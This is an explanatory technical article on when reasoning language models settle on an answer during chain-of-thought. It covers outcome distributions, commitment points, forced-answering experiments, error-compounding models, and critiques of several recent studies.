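# How chain-of-thought reasoning narrows the options a language model still considers

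## What it means for a reasoning model's options to narrow

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and on a hard problem it can run to many thousands of words. Reasoning models do much better at mathematics, programming and science than models that answer straight away, and the usual explanation is that the writing lets them work through the problem. But whatever a model has already written influences everything it writes afterwards, so it might settle on an answer in the first few lines of its trace and do little in the rest except defend it. This would matter for safety as well as accuracy, because some developers train models to reason about written safety rules before they reply (a method called deliberative alignment), and because people read traces to check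 what models are doing.

### How a model writes, and what its training rewards

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the result back into the model. Drawing a token this way is called sampling. In the book's example, the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the next token has a 44% probability of being "all" and a 33% probability of being "the". Once "all" has been added, the probability that "the" comes next is 77%. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens.

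Because the draw is random, the same question can produce quite different traces. The model also can't erase what it has written. It can write that its last step was wrong, but the wrong step stays in the text and keeps affecting the probabilities of what follows. The part of a trace written up to a given point is its prefix, and every later token depends on all of it.

Models learn to write long traces mainly through reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts at problems more likely in future. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such method. The model in training, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program gave credit for a correct final answer and equal credit for putting the working between the right markers. The algorithm then made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. On problems from AIME 2024, an American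 mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer although length was not rewarded. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. A trace that reached the right answer in its first line and then added padding would have scored as well as one that derived it, so this kind of reward does not directly encourage a model to keep a question open or penalise it for settling early.

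### The outcome distribution

To say that a model's options narrow, we need a way to count them. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used an outcome distribution in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. The model continues from the same prefix many times, and the proportion of runs that end in each answer estimates how likely that answer still is. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write the same quantity as pₖ(a), the probability that the final answer is a, given the question and the first k tokens of the trace.

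Suppose we ask a model what a £100 coat costs after a shop raises the price by 20% and later takes 20% off the new price. The model considers three answers at the start, and the invented figures below track them through a short trace.

| Written so far | £100 | £96 | £80 | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| The rise takes the coat to £120. | 45% | 50% | 5% | 2.4 |
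| A fifth of £120 is £24. | 2% | 97% | 1% | 1.2 |
| £120 less £24 is £96. | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% | 1.0 |

The last column shows the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), a measure used by Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues. It equals 3 when three answers are equally likely and 1 when only one is left. They also identify the commitment point, the first place from which a single answer's probability stays at or above a set threshold (80% in their analysis) until the end. In the coat trace, the commitment point comes after the second sentence. The answer that was most likely early on was wrong, and a different answer replaced it.

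The estimates are rough because Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues drew only 16 continuations from each prefix. An answer with a true probability of 10% will fail to appear in 16 draws nearly one time in five, so even when every continuation gives the same answer, the model could still reach a different one.

Many researchers instead cut the trace and make the model answer at once, a procedure called forced answering that takes less compute. It measures whether the model can already give the answer, which is different from whether its eventual answer is predictable. In a long multiplication, a competent model left to work from the start will nearly always arrive at the same product, so the outcome distribution is concentrated on one answer before the first word. The same model will often be wrong if it has to give the product immediately, because it needs the working to get there. In *The Last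 Word Often Wins* (2026), a small model stopped after its first step on school mathematics could give fewer than 4% of the answers it eventually got right. On the arithmetic traces in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), forced answers became correct and stayed correct only near the end. A claim that an answer "was fixed" at some point is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it rests on forced answering or on the outcome distribution.

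### Three claims that come apart

People who worry about narrowing usually mean one of three things. The first is that the answer settles early within a single trace. The second is that many traces for the same question end in fewer different answers, or use fewer different approaches, than they could. The third is error entrenchment, in which an early mistake survives and shapes the later reasoning. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

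In the coat example, suppose half of all traces begin with the claim that a rise and a fall of the same size cancel out, and finish at £100, while the other half begin with the £120 and finish at £96. Every trace has settled on its answer after one sentence, yet anyone who runs the model twenty times will see each answer about ten times. Early commitment cannot reduce the variety across traces, because that variety is the outcome distribution before the first word, which nothing later in a particular trace can change.

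Bigelow and colleagues found a real case of this kind in GPT-3.5, now an old model. The question concerned an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. From then on, the outcome distribution was concentrated on Mia Sara. In this trace, the answer settled early and an error persisted, although new traces sampled from the start would still have ended with Robin Tunney more often than with any other name.

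Traces can also resemble each other while the answer in each remains open. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a trace and found that many traces pass through confident guesses that the model later drops. With gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, separate traces of the same mathematics problem shared most of these guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical sets. The guesses also tended to appear at similar points.

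Error entrenchment, where a mistake lasts throughout a trace, can occur even if the model never settles on an answer. In a detective puzzle with five suspects, for example, a trace might wrongly clear the culprit in its first line and then waver among the other four until the end. A lasting mistake also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a second model check traces for logical flaws. On one set of multi-step reasoning problems, it flagged at least one flaw in 67.2% of the traces that reached the correct answer.

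### When narrowing is premature

Solving a problem requires ruling answers out, so narrowing is not in itself a fault. Some narrowing is mathematically unavoidable, on average, whenever the text bears on the answer. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five open-weight models at every tenth of their length and forced an answer at each point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy across the models ranged from 30.8% to 42.3% with no reasoning and from 49.0% to 73.1% with the full trace. The probability of the eventual answer rose with accuracy. An equally long trace from another question brought no comparable gain, so the improvement came from the content of the reasoning.

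Settling on an answer early is not obviously bad. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen models and found that, in the most accurate pairings of model and task, the model considered fewer answers and settled on one sooner than was typical for the task. This may only mean that able models find the questions easy. Most of the sixteen were small and were not reasoning models in the full sense, and the traces stopped at 600 tokens, so it is unclear how far the result applies to very long traces. Narrowing also doesn't show that the model is reaching the right answer, since Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose on wrong answers at much the same rate as on right ones.

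A model commits prematurely if its answer settles before it has used relevant evidence, or if the answer stays wrong when it could still have been corrected. Suppose a £100 price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. A model that settles on £100 because the rise and fall "cancel" has committed prematurely, since it never took the intermediate price of £120 into account. Settling on £96 is not premature if the trace has already worked out a fifth of £120.

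Doctors use the term premature closure for accepting a diagnosis early and giving the alternatives too little thought. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 58 medical students to diagnose 12 written cases. A misleading detail at the start of a case reduced mean accuracy from 0.27 to 0.11, and the students then spent less time per word on the case. The same detail at the end also reduced accuracy, to 0.17, but didn't reliably change the time. The researchers had told the students to work quickly, which may have enlarged the effect, and they acknowledge that the students may have read on mainly to confirm a first idea. The parallel with models is loose because a student can skim, whereas a language model processes every token of the question whatever it has written so far. For a model, the question is whether the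 later evidence influenced the answer.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a preliminary study of one open-weight model, describes a task in which the model had to choose how to get to a car wash. The model's answer was to walk. Its reasoning was careful and consistent, but it never settled how the car would get there, which determines the right answer. Between 85% and 100% of the traces committed to the wrong answer, depending on the condition.

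Most working definitions of "premature" cover only part of the test. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), an error counts as premature if the wrong option is in the lead by the middle of the trace and never loses it. That was true of 33.8% of the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that takes images as well as text. This definition captures the timing, but not whether anything in the second half should have changed the answer. Gai and colleagues forced answers at eleven points along each trace and called a trace prematurely confident if agreement with its final answer failed to climb steadily (a rank correlation below 0.4). On a set of commonsense questions, these traces averaged 0.47 flaws each, against 0.17 in the others. On graduate-level science, the averages were closer, at 2.78 and 2.50. One of the flaws they counted, overlooking strong evidence in the question, comes close to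 what "premature" ought to mean, and on law-school admission questions it was 4.5 times as common in the prematurely confident traces. But the correlation will also be low when a question is so easy that the model has the right answer from the start, and in that case settling early does no harm.

It is harder to establish whether the model could have corrected its mistake. Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models the unfinished traces of weaker ones that were heading for a wrong answer. The stronger models often repeated the mistake when they had to answer at once, but often recovered when they were allowed to continue reasoning. Whether an error looks correctable can therefore depend on the test procedure. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues separate failures in which the model favoured the right answer at first from those in which it never did. A model that never favours the right answer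 may simply be unable to solve the problem, in which case it would be odd to blame the trace for ruling that answer out.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have come at these claims from eight directions.

- Mathematical arguments work out what adding text must do, on average, to the spread of possible answers.
- Forced answering shows when the answer stops changing; in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), a large share of the tokens came after the last change.
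- Resampling restarts a trace many times from the same prefix, and in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) correct answers came back more often than wrong ones.
- Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, can pick up a settled answer from inside, and steering alters those activations to see what they cause.
- Planted errors test how much a wrong start matters: when Scalena and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the numbers written before the answer had settled, it survived in 61% of runs, against 95% when they did the same to the text after that point.
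- Labelling finished traces shows what models write down; in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), they put forward only one distinct answer about 87% of the time, while making eight proposals on average.
- Comparisons across many samples measure variety directly, often through coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts.
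- Trials of remedies try to keep alternatives open, as Gai and colleagues did by rewarding models whose confidence builds gradually.

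## Why writing out reasoning should narrow the answer in theory

The rules of probability imply that some narrowing is unavoidable. Theories of how narrowing goes wrong add further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

### Why uncertainty falls on average

In the earlier example, the price of a £100 coat rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. Suppose that, before the model writes anything, 50% of its traces will end at £100, 30% at £96 and 20% at £80. Its first sentence is equally likely to be "The rise and the fall cancel out" or "The two percentages apply to different prices". The invented figures below show how each sentence changes the outcome distribution. Entropy, given here in bits, measures uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

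| | £100 | £96 | £80 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sentence | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits |
| After "cancel out" | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.92 bits |
| After "different prices" | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.49 bits |
| Average of the two outcomes | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.20 bits |

The average of the two new distributions is exactly the old one, because the 30% of traces that end at £96 already include those that begin with either sentence. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define pₖ(a) as an average over every way the trace could continue, so the expected value of pₖ₊₁(a) is pₖ(a). Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

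Average entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 1.20. A mixture of distributions is at least as uncertain as its parts are on average, so E[H(pₖ₊₁)] ≤ H(pₖ), where H is the entropy and E the expected value. The two sides are equal only if the new text carries no information about the answer. A particular sentence can still leave the entropy unchanged, as "different prices" does here, or raise it.

Once the model has written its answer, the entropy of the answer is zero. The drops in entropy along a trace must therefore add up, on average, to the entropy at the start, and the model must commit to an answer eventually, even if only when it writes it. Since narrowing has to happen, detecting it alone is uninformative. The informative findings are when the answer settled and whether it was right.

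The same arithmetic makes late reversals rare. An answer with a probability of 5% can climb to 80% in at most one trace in sixteen, because otherwise its average probability would exceed 5%. Rare reversals of a nearly certain answer are therefore not evidence that the model resists changing its answer.

The argument doesn't establish how fast the entropy must fall. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the uncertainty of a small reasoning model stayed high through a long exploratory stretch and then fell abruptly. The timing also varies widely between traces. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured the commitment point as a fraction of the trace and found a standard deviation of 0.32 among traces from the same model on the same task, twice the variation between models. Models committed earlier after instruction tuning (further training on examples of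 good replies) and later at higher temperatures.

### Certainty and correctness

In the coat example, only the mistaken sentence reduced the entropy. It cut the probability of the correct answer, £96, from 30% to 10%. Averaged over both sentences, that probability stays at 30%, because the outcome distribution already allows for all the reasoning still to come. The expected accuracy of the eventual answer therefore cannot rise as a trace proceeds, although forced answers can become more accurate.

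Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, prove that a model can become more certain without becoming more likely to be correct. The assumption in their title is that steps that reduce entropy also make the correct answer more likely on average. Testing this directly would have taken too many resources, so they measured the correlation between entropy and the improbability of the correct answer along each trace. A correlation of 1 would mean that the correct answer always became more likely as the model became more certain.

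For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the correlation on school mathematics was −0.32 before instruction tuning and 0.76 after it. Training can evidently direct the narrowing toward correct answers, but the effect depends on the task. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.80 on the same problems and −0.77 on competition algebra. The paper attributes failures on the algebra to problems that are too hard for a model, but this explanation fits poorly with the result for the distilled model, the only reasoning model in the set.

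A model's outcome distribution follows the averaging rule by definition, but the confidence expressed in its trace may not. A rational reasoner who expected to become more confident would already be more confident, so its current confidence should not predict which way that confidence will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a judge model rate the belief expressed at each step, on questions such as forecasts and whether a conference would accept a paper. In 51 of 54 chain-of-thought set-ups, higher beliefs tended to rise further and lower ones to fall. This looks like entrenchment, but a trace that opened tentatively and ended firmly would give the same result even if its eventual answer had been fixed from the start.

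### Compounding errors and recovery

A well-known pessimistic argument concerns mistakes rather than uncertainty. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) credit the AI researcher Yann LeCun with applying it to large language models in 2023. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake, all n steps are correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2% per step, 36% of traces are still correct after 50 steps and about 0.004% after 500.

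One reply is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, and they give these key tokens a separate error rate from the rest. If each token that matters has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token text has a 0.004% chance of avoiding any such error when every token matters, and a 40% chance when only 90 do. But if key tokens still make up 9% of longer texts, that chance still falls exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that key tokens become sparser as texts get longer, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together.

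Independence is doubtful too, and papers disagree about what follows if it fails. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the formula as an upper limit, on the grounds that errors which make further errors more likely can only reduce success. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) takes the opposite view, which is right if the overall error rate stays the same. For example, 100 traces of 50 steps each, with a 2% error rate per step, contain about 100 errors. If the errors are scattered at random, about 36 traces have no errors; if they occur in clumps of five, about 82 have none. Errors do seem to clump, since *The Deterministic Horizon* reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a mistaken one.

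The more important reply is that models can repair mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, describe a model that revises its answer round after round. In each round, a correct answer becomes wrong with probability a, and a wrong answer becomes correct with probability b. If the first answer is right with probability p₀, the probability of being right after i rounds is

pᵢ = L + (1 − a − b)ⁱ(p₀ − L), where L = b/(a + b).

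The formula also works for the steps of a single trace if "correct" means the reasoning is on course. The table applies it to a trace that starts on course and has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step.

| Chance of recovery per step | Correct after 50 steps | Correct after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 48% | 33% |
| 5% | 72% | 71% |
| 10% | 83% | 83% |

If a wrong trace has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, accuracy levels off at 83%, where the number of traces going wrong (2% of the correct ones) equals the number coming right (10% of the wrong ones). Even a 1% chance of recovery keeps accuracy from sinking towards zero. The recovery rate is therefore the quantity to measure, and researchers try to estimate it by planting errors in traces.

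Wang and colleagues keep both rates constant for a given question. This assumption is less plausible within a single trace, where earlier mistakes stay in the text. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches what would happen if every past error raised the risk of another. The failure rate at step t would be q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate after an error-free prefix and c is the weight of earlier errors. If q were 2% and c were 0.05, the failure rate would reach 22% by step 50. The value of c here is invented, and the paper does not estimate one.

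There is some evidence of this kind of effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models kept a running total over many turns, and their own past errors led to more errors. Hiding all but the most recent turns improved their performance. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), however, the effect disappeared in thinking mode, in which a model writes a reasoning trace before it replies. Results from models that answer directly may therefore be weak evidence about reasoning models.

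Recovery probably also depends on whether anything exposes the mistake. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) fits separate recovery rates for malformed commands, which the computer rejects, and well-formed but mistaken commands, which run without an error message. A false step in a written argument is usually more like a well-formed but mistaken command, since nothing outside the model flags it.

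### The Hypothesis Lock-In Model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, work out what would happen if recovery were impossible. In their Hypothesis Lock-In Model, a language model first draws a hypothesis, h₀, from the possibilities the question suggests. It then writes its trace, with each token depending on the question, h₀ and the text so far. Finally, it gives an answer and states its confidence.

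Hiremath and Hiremath assume that each new token is at least as likely as the one before to agree with the model's first hypothesis, h₀. The model's stated confidence depends on how much of the trace agrees with h₀, so it rises as the trace gets longer. Accuracy stays the same because it depends only on whether h₀ was right. If h₀ is right 60% of the time and confidence grows from 70% to 95%, the model's overconfidence grows from 10 percentage points to 35.

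The assumptions nearly contain the conclusion that extra reasoning leaves accuracy unchanged, because one of them is that h₀ never changes. In the previous model's terms, the chances of going wrong and of recovering are both zero after the first step. Choosing h₀ removes all the entropy, and the rest of the trace adds no information about the answer. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models revise their hypotheses, and they present their propositions as describing one regime. How often a model is in that regime remains to be shown.

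They do make a testable prediction that as the model is allowed more reasoning, the gap between its confidence and accuracy should first shrink as it corrects superficial mistakes, then widen as it settles on an answer. They tested this on 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. Llama-3.1-8B answered under four instructions, which ranged from replying directly to trying several approaches and checking the work. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered only without reasoning, so its results don't test the prediction.

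Calibration error, in the last column below, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy within each group.

| Reasoning (Llama-3.1-8B) | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 49 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73% | 25 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65% | 34 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 74% | 25 points | 0.015 |

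Calibration error rose with light reasoning and then fell with medium and heavy reasoning, the reverse of the predicted pattern. Accuracy also rose from 46% to 74%, which should not happen if the first hypothesis always survives. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that brief reasoning reinforces a first guess and that longer reasoning sometimes overturns it. This is reasonable, but it contradicts the assumption their model depends on, that the first hypothesis always survives.

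The data cannot support a strong conclusion. Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence rating, and the model may well have failed to give a number most often when it was unsure. The figures are also inconsistent. By the paper's formula, the calibration error cannot be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, yet it is smaller in every row.

Hiremath and Hiremath also point out that the model gave the same wrong answer to the syllogism, with full confidence, both without reasoning and with light reasoning. But these were separate runs, so they show that the model is prone to this mistake, not that a mistake, once written, survived the reasoning that followed.

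### The finite-answer theory of commitment

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, try to date commitment without assuming that it is permanent. They start with a fixed set of possible answers and the exact phrases that would express them, such as "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". At each token before the answer appears, they compute the probability that the model would write each phrase next. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is δ:

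δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no).

A positive δ favours yes and a negative one favours no. When δ is 2, "yes" has 88% of the two answers' combined probability. The calculation uses the model's probabilities, so it doesn't require repeated sampling or a trained probe.

The answer's onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer. The commitment time is the earliest point before onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the preference never flips. The lead is the number of tokens between the two. Zhang and colleagues measured the lead mainly in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model filled in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even or, in another version, whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another.

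The verdict typically began 37 to 54 tokens into the response. The model's preference settled before that, by a mean of 17 to 20 tokens in the odd-or-even tasks and 31 in the comparison task. In a rerun with stricter formatting, this lead shrank to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for odd-or-even and 13.7 for the comparison. The template for the main task makes the lead less surprising, because the fourth line already gives the answer by stating whether the total is even or odd, and the verdict comes on the fifth. A lead of three or four tokens is about the distance from one line to the next.

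This measure is closer to forced answering than to the outcome distribution, because δ describes what the model would write if it gave its verdict immediately. The measure also depends on which phrases are scored. When Zhang and colleagues scored bare labels instead of complete answer lines, the preferred answer changed at up to 11% of the points they checked.

Commitment in this sense can be identified only after the trace ends, because until then the preference could still flip. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped at the first strong preference whose direction had held for three tokens. In the odd-or-even tasks, the answer at that point matched the final one only 51% to 52% of the time, little better than chance. In the comparison task, where preferences flipped less often, it matched 95% of the time. Rules tuned to each task had match rates of 90% to 100% in the rerun.

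The theory also does not cover whether the answer is right. δ refers only to the answer the model favours, whereas training a probe to predict whether a model will answer correctly requires the true answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 10 of the 64 comparison problems wrong. In eight of those, it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before writing it, compared with a mean lead of 32.9 tokens when it was right.

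## Experiments that stop the reasoning early and ask for the answer

The most direct way to find out when a model settles on an answer is to stop its reasoning partway and make it answer, which is called forced answering. Doing this at many points in a trace shows how the answer changes as the text grows. The method doesn't require access to the model's activations, and it provides much of the evidence for early commitment.

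### The procedure

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted to know how much of a model's reasoning was post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it when the conclusion was already certain. They had a chat model with 175 billion parameters write 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They then treated each trace as follows:

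1. Split the trace into sentences.
2. Cut it back to nothing, then to its first sentence, then to its first two, and so on up to the full trace.
3. After each cut, ask for the most likely answer and record the option with the highest probability.
4. Check whether that option matches the answer given after the full trace.

If the answer had stopped changing by some point, they took the remaining sentences to be post hoc.

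The results depended heavily on the test. On three sets of school science questions, the model's answer after the full trace differed from its answer with no trace less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the two differed more than 60% of the time. Difficulty explains much of this difference. Without reasoning, the model got between 82% and 96% of the science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems, so a trace had few wrong science answers to correct. Reasoning can also change answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet early answers disagreed with final ones more often than on any test except AQuA.

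More capable models appear to commit to an answer earlier on this measure. On seven of the eight tests, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often after reasoning than a 13-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, answers also changed less often with larger models and with easier sums.

The traces averaged four sentences, and the model was not a reasoning model in the current sense. Later studies apply the same steps to traces that run to thousands of tokens. Reasoning models output a marker when their reasoning ends, so researchers also insert that marker after the cut and begin the answer themselves, with words such as "Therefore, the final answer is".

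### Reading an answer trajectory

Suppose a model writes a six-sentence trace for a question with four options, and forced answering gives the results in the middle column below.

| Written so far | Forced answer | Smoothed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C | C |
| One sentence | C | C |
| Two sentences | B | C |
| Three sentences | C | C |
| Four sentences | D | C |
| Five sentences | D | D |
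| Six sentences | D | D |

The answer B is a brief flip, since the model returns to C one sentence later. The change from C to D is a lasting switch. The commitment point comes after the fourth sentence, because the forced answer is D from there to the end. If the sentences are equally long, the model writes a third of its trace after committing.

Brief changes of answer are common and may not mean much. If the reasoning is cut just after a sentence that discusses option B, the model could answer B even if it was about to reject that option. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* therefore smooths its trajectories by accepting a new answer only after several identical forced answers in a row. The last column of the table applies this rule with a threshold of two, and it shows one change of answer, compared with three in the unsmoothed column.

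Smoothing detects the switch to D a sentence late, and it can miss a switch altogether. If the forced answers were C six times and then D after the last sentence, the smoothed answer would be C throughout. The trace would count as one in which the answer never changed, although the reasoning had changed it at the end.

### How often the answer changes

In the same paper, the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. These figures are averages over four very different kinds of task.

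| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer changed, raw | Answer changed, smoothed | Tokens after last change, raw | Tokens after last change, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 555 | 867 |
| Numerical answer | 80.6% | 76.5% | 847 | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 148 | 107 |
| Choosing a software tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 647 | 856 |

Both headline figures fit the smoothed data. Weighted by the number of questions in each task, the rate of change is 31% in the smoothed data and 37% in the raw data. The unweighted average token count is 756 in the smoothed data and 549 in the raw data.

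Questions that asked the model to pick a tool from a list lower the overall rate of answer changes, because the model almost always picked the same tool without reasoning as it did after reasoning. Excluding those questions, the answer changed in 43% of smoothed trajectories and 51% of raw ones. The token counts seem to cover only traces in which the answer changed. For tool choice, that would leave about a dozen traces after smoothing, yet they account for a quarter of the 760-token average.

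The model did not generally decide early on the numerical questions, which came from a mathematics dataset. Four in five answers changed, and when the researchers removed the reasoning entirely, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points, compared with about 15 on multiple choice. The other models in the paper behaved similarly. Across all models, the raw rate of change ranged from 32% to 50% on multiple choice and from 69% to 92% on numerical questions.

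The paper also covers three harder sets of questions. The answer changed in 61% of raw trajectories on Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very difficult expert questions), 65% on GPQA Diamond and 73% on problems from AIME 2026. According to the paper, 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens on these sets came after the last change (16% to 50% without smoothing). Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was only 5%, so most of the answers that never changed must have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the questions were too hard for the model.

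Even when a model rarely changes its answer, much of its accuracy can come from the end of the trace. In the study by Ballon and colleagues, the accuracy of forced answers rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace, both on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a much larger set of exam questions with up to ten options each. But the models also got some questions right with no reasoning and wrong with the full trace. This happened on 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions, depending on the model, and on 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions.

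### Where the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues asked where in a trace the change happens and whether it is gradual. After every sentence, they recorded the forced answer and the model's confidence in it, measured as the probability of the answer's first token. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary.

Any rising series has a largest rise, so the definition doesn't guarantee an abrupt change. The size of the largest rise is better evidence of one. In 3,119 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for competition-style mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. So in most traces, a single sentence took the model from having no confident answer to having its final one.

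The position of that sentence depended more on the model than on the task. In Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, it often came after only 13% to 23% of the tokens, while in gpt-oss-20b it came after 43% to 68%. Confidence stayed high from that point to the end of the trace, but sentences that opened with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after it as before. Such words are therefore a poor guide to whether the answer might still change.

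These results cover only selected traces. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which the full trace raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. The second rule should remove nearly every trace with a wrong final answer, so the remaining traces are mostly ones in which the reasoning worked. The jump in confidence may simply mark the sentence in which the model finished solving the problem. If so, the text after that sentence is checking, which may be wasteful, but the model did not settle on its answer too early.

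Before the boundary, the model often made confident guesses that it later dropped. The paper found at least one in 41% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on mathematics, 65% on GPQA Diamond, and nearly all on a set of logic puzzles. Mathematics traces with such guesses were more than twice as long as those without, at 688 tokens against 306. These dropped guesses are hard to reconcile with a theory in which the first hypothesis always survives. However, the counts don't show how often models escape from a wrong guess, because the analysis excluded traces that ended in a wrong answer, including any that stayed on a wrong guess.

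Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text after the boundary has any effect. They took gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 problems, changed a random share of the numbers by up to five, and forced the model to answer. The two versions of the test differed both in which text was kept and in where the errors were.

| Text the model saw | Where the numbers were altered | Answer survived, 20% altered | Answer survived, 50% altered |
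|---|---|---|---|
| Only the part up to the boundary | Throughout that part | 61% | 27% |
| The full trace | Only after the boundary | 95% | 72% |

The paper takes this as evidence that reasoning after the boundary is "epiphenomenal", a by-product with little or no influence on the answer. But the two conditions aren't comparable, because errors placed only after the boundary leave intact the passage that was enough on its own to produce the answer, while errors before the boundary leave the model no intact reasoning to use. The 95% therefore shows that the later text isn't needed when the earlier text is sound, which the cuts had already established.

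Checking is useful when something has gone wrong, so a better test would put errors in the early passage and let the model continue, to see whether its checks restored the correct answer. Even the existing result doesn't fit very well with the strong claim that the later text has no influence, since altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

### Early answers that are wrong

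*The Image Still Has a Say* covers traces that end in a wrong answer, which Scalena and colleagues' selection mostly removes. The researchers scored every option for Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the start of its reasoning and after each quarter. The wrong option took its permanent lead by the midpoint in 33.8% of errors and in the second half in the rest, so early commitment is the less common pattern even among mistakes.

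In these traces, the correct option began ahead on average, with a score of 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong option the model eventually chose. After a quarter of the reasoning, the correct option was behind, at 0.266 against 0.285. The paper concludes that the model settles on the wrong option within the first quarter. That conclusion puts too much weight on a difference of 0.019 between two averages, particularly since the model settled on most of its individual wrong answers later.

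At the end of each trace, the researchers also replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and scored the options again. This lowered the correct option's score by 0.074 and the chosen option's by 0.015, so the image was still favoring the correct option after the text had put a wrong one ahead. This result comes closer to showing premature commitment than timing alone could, because it suggests that the model had relevant evidence and gave it too little weight. However, the paper doesn't report how many correct answers settle by the midpoint. If a third of them also do, early settling is not a sign of error.

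Gai and colleagues compared traces that committed early with traces that did not, using two 32-billion-parameter models, one of them a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At each cut, they measured the share of forced answers that matched the final answer. They call the series of these shares the confidence trajectory. In one of their examples of gradual reasoning, the share climbs from 12% to 99%. In a trace that commits early, it is high from the start and stays flat, so the rank correlation they use to sort traces is low.

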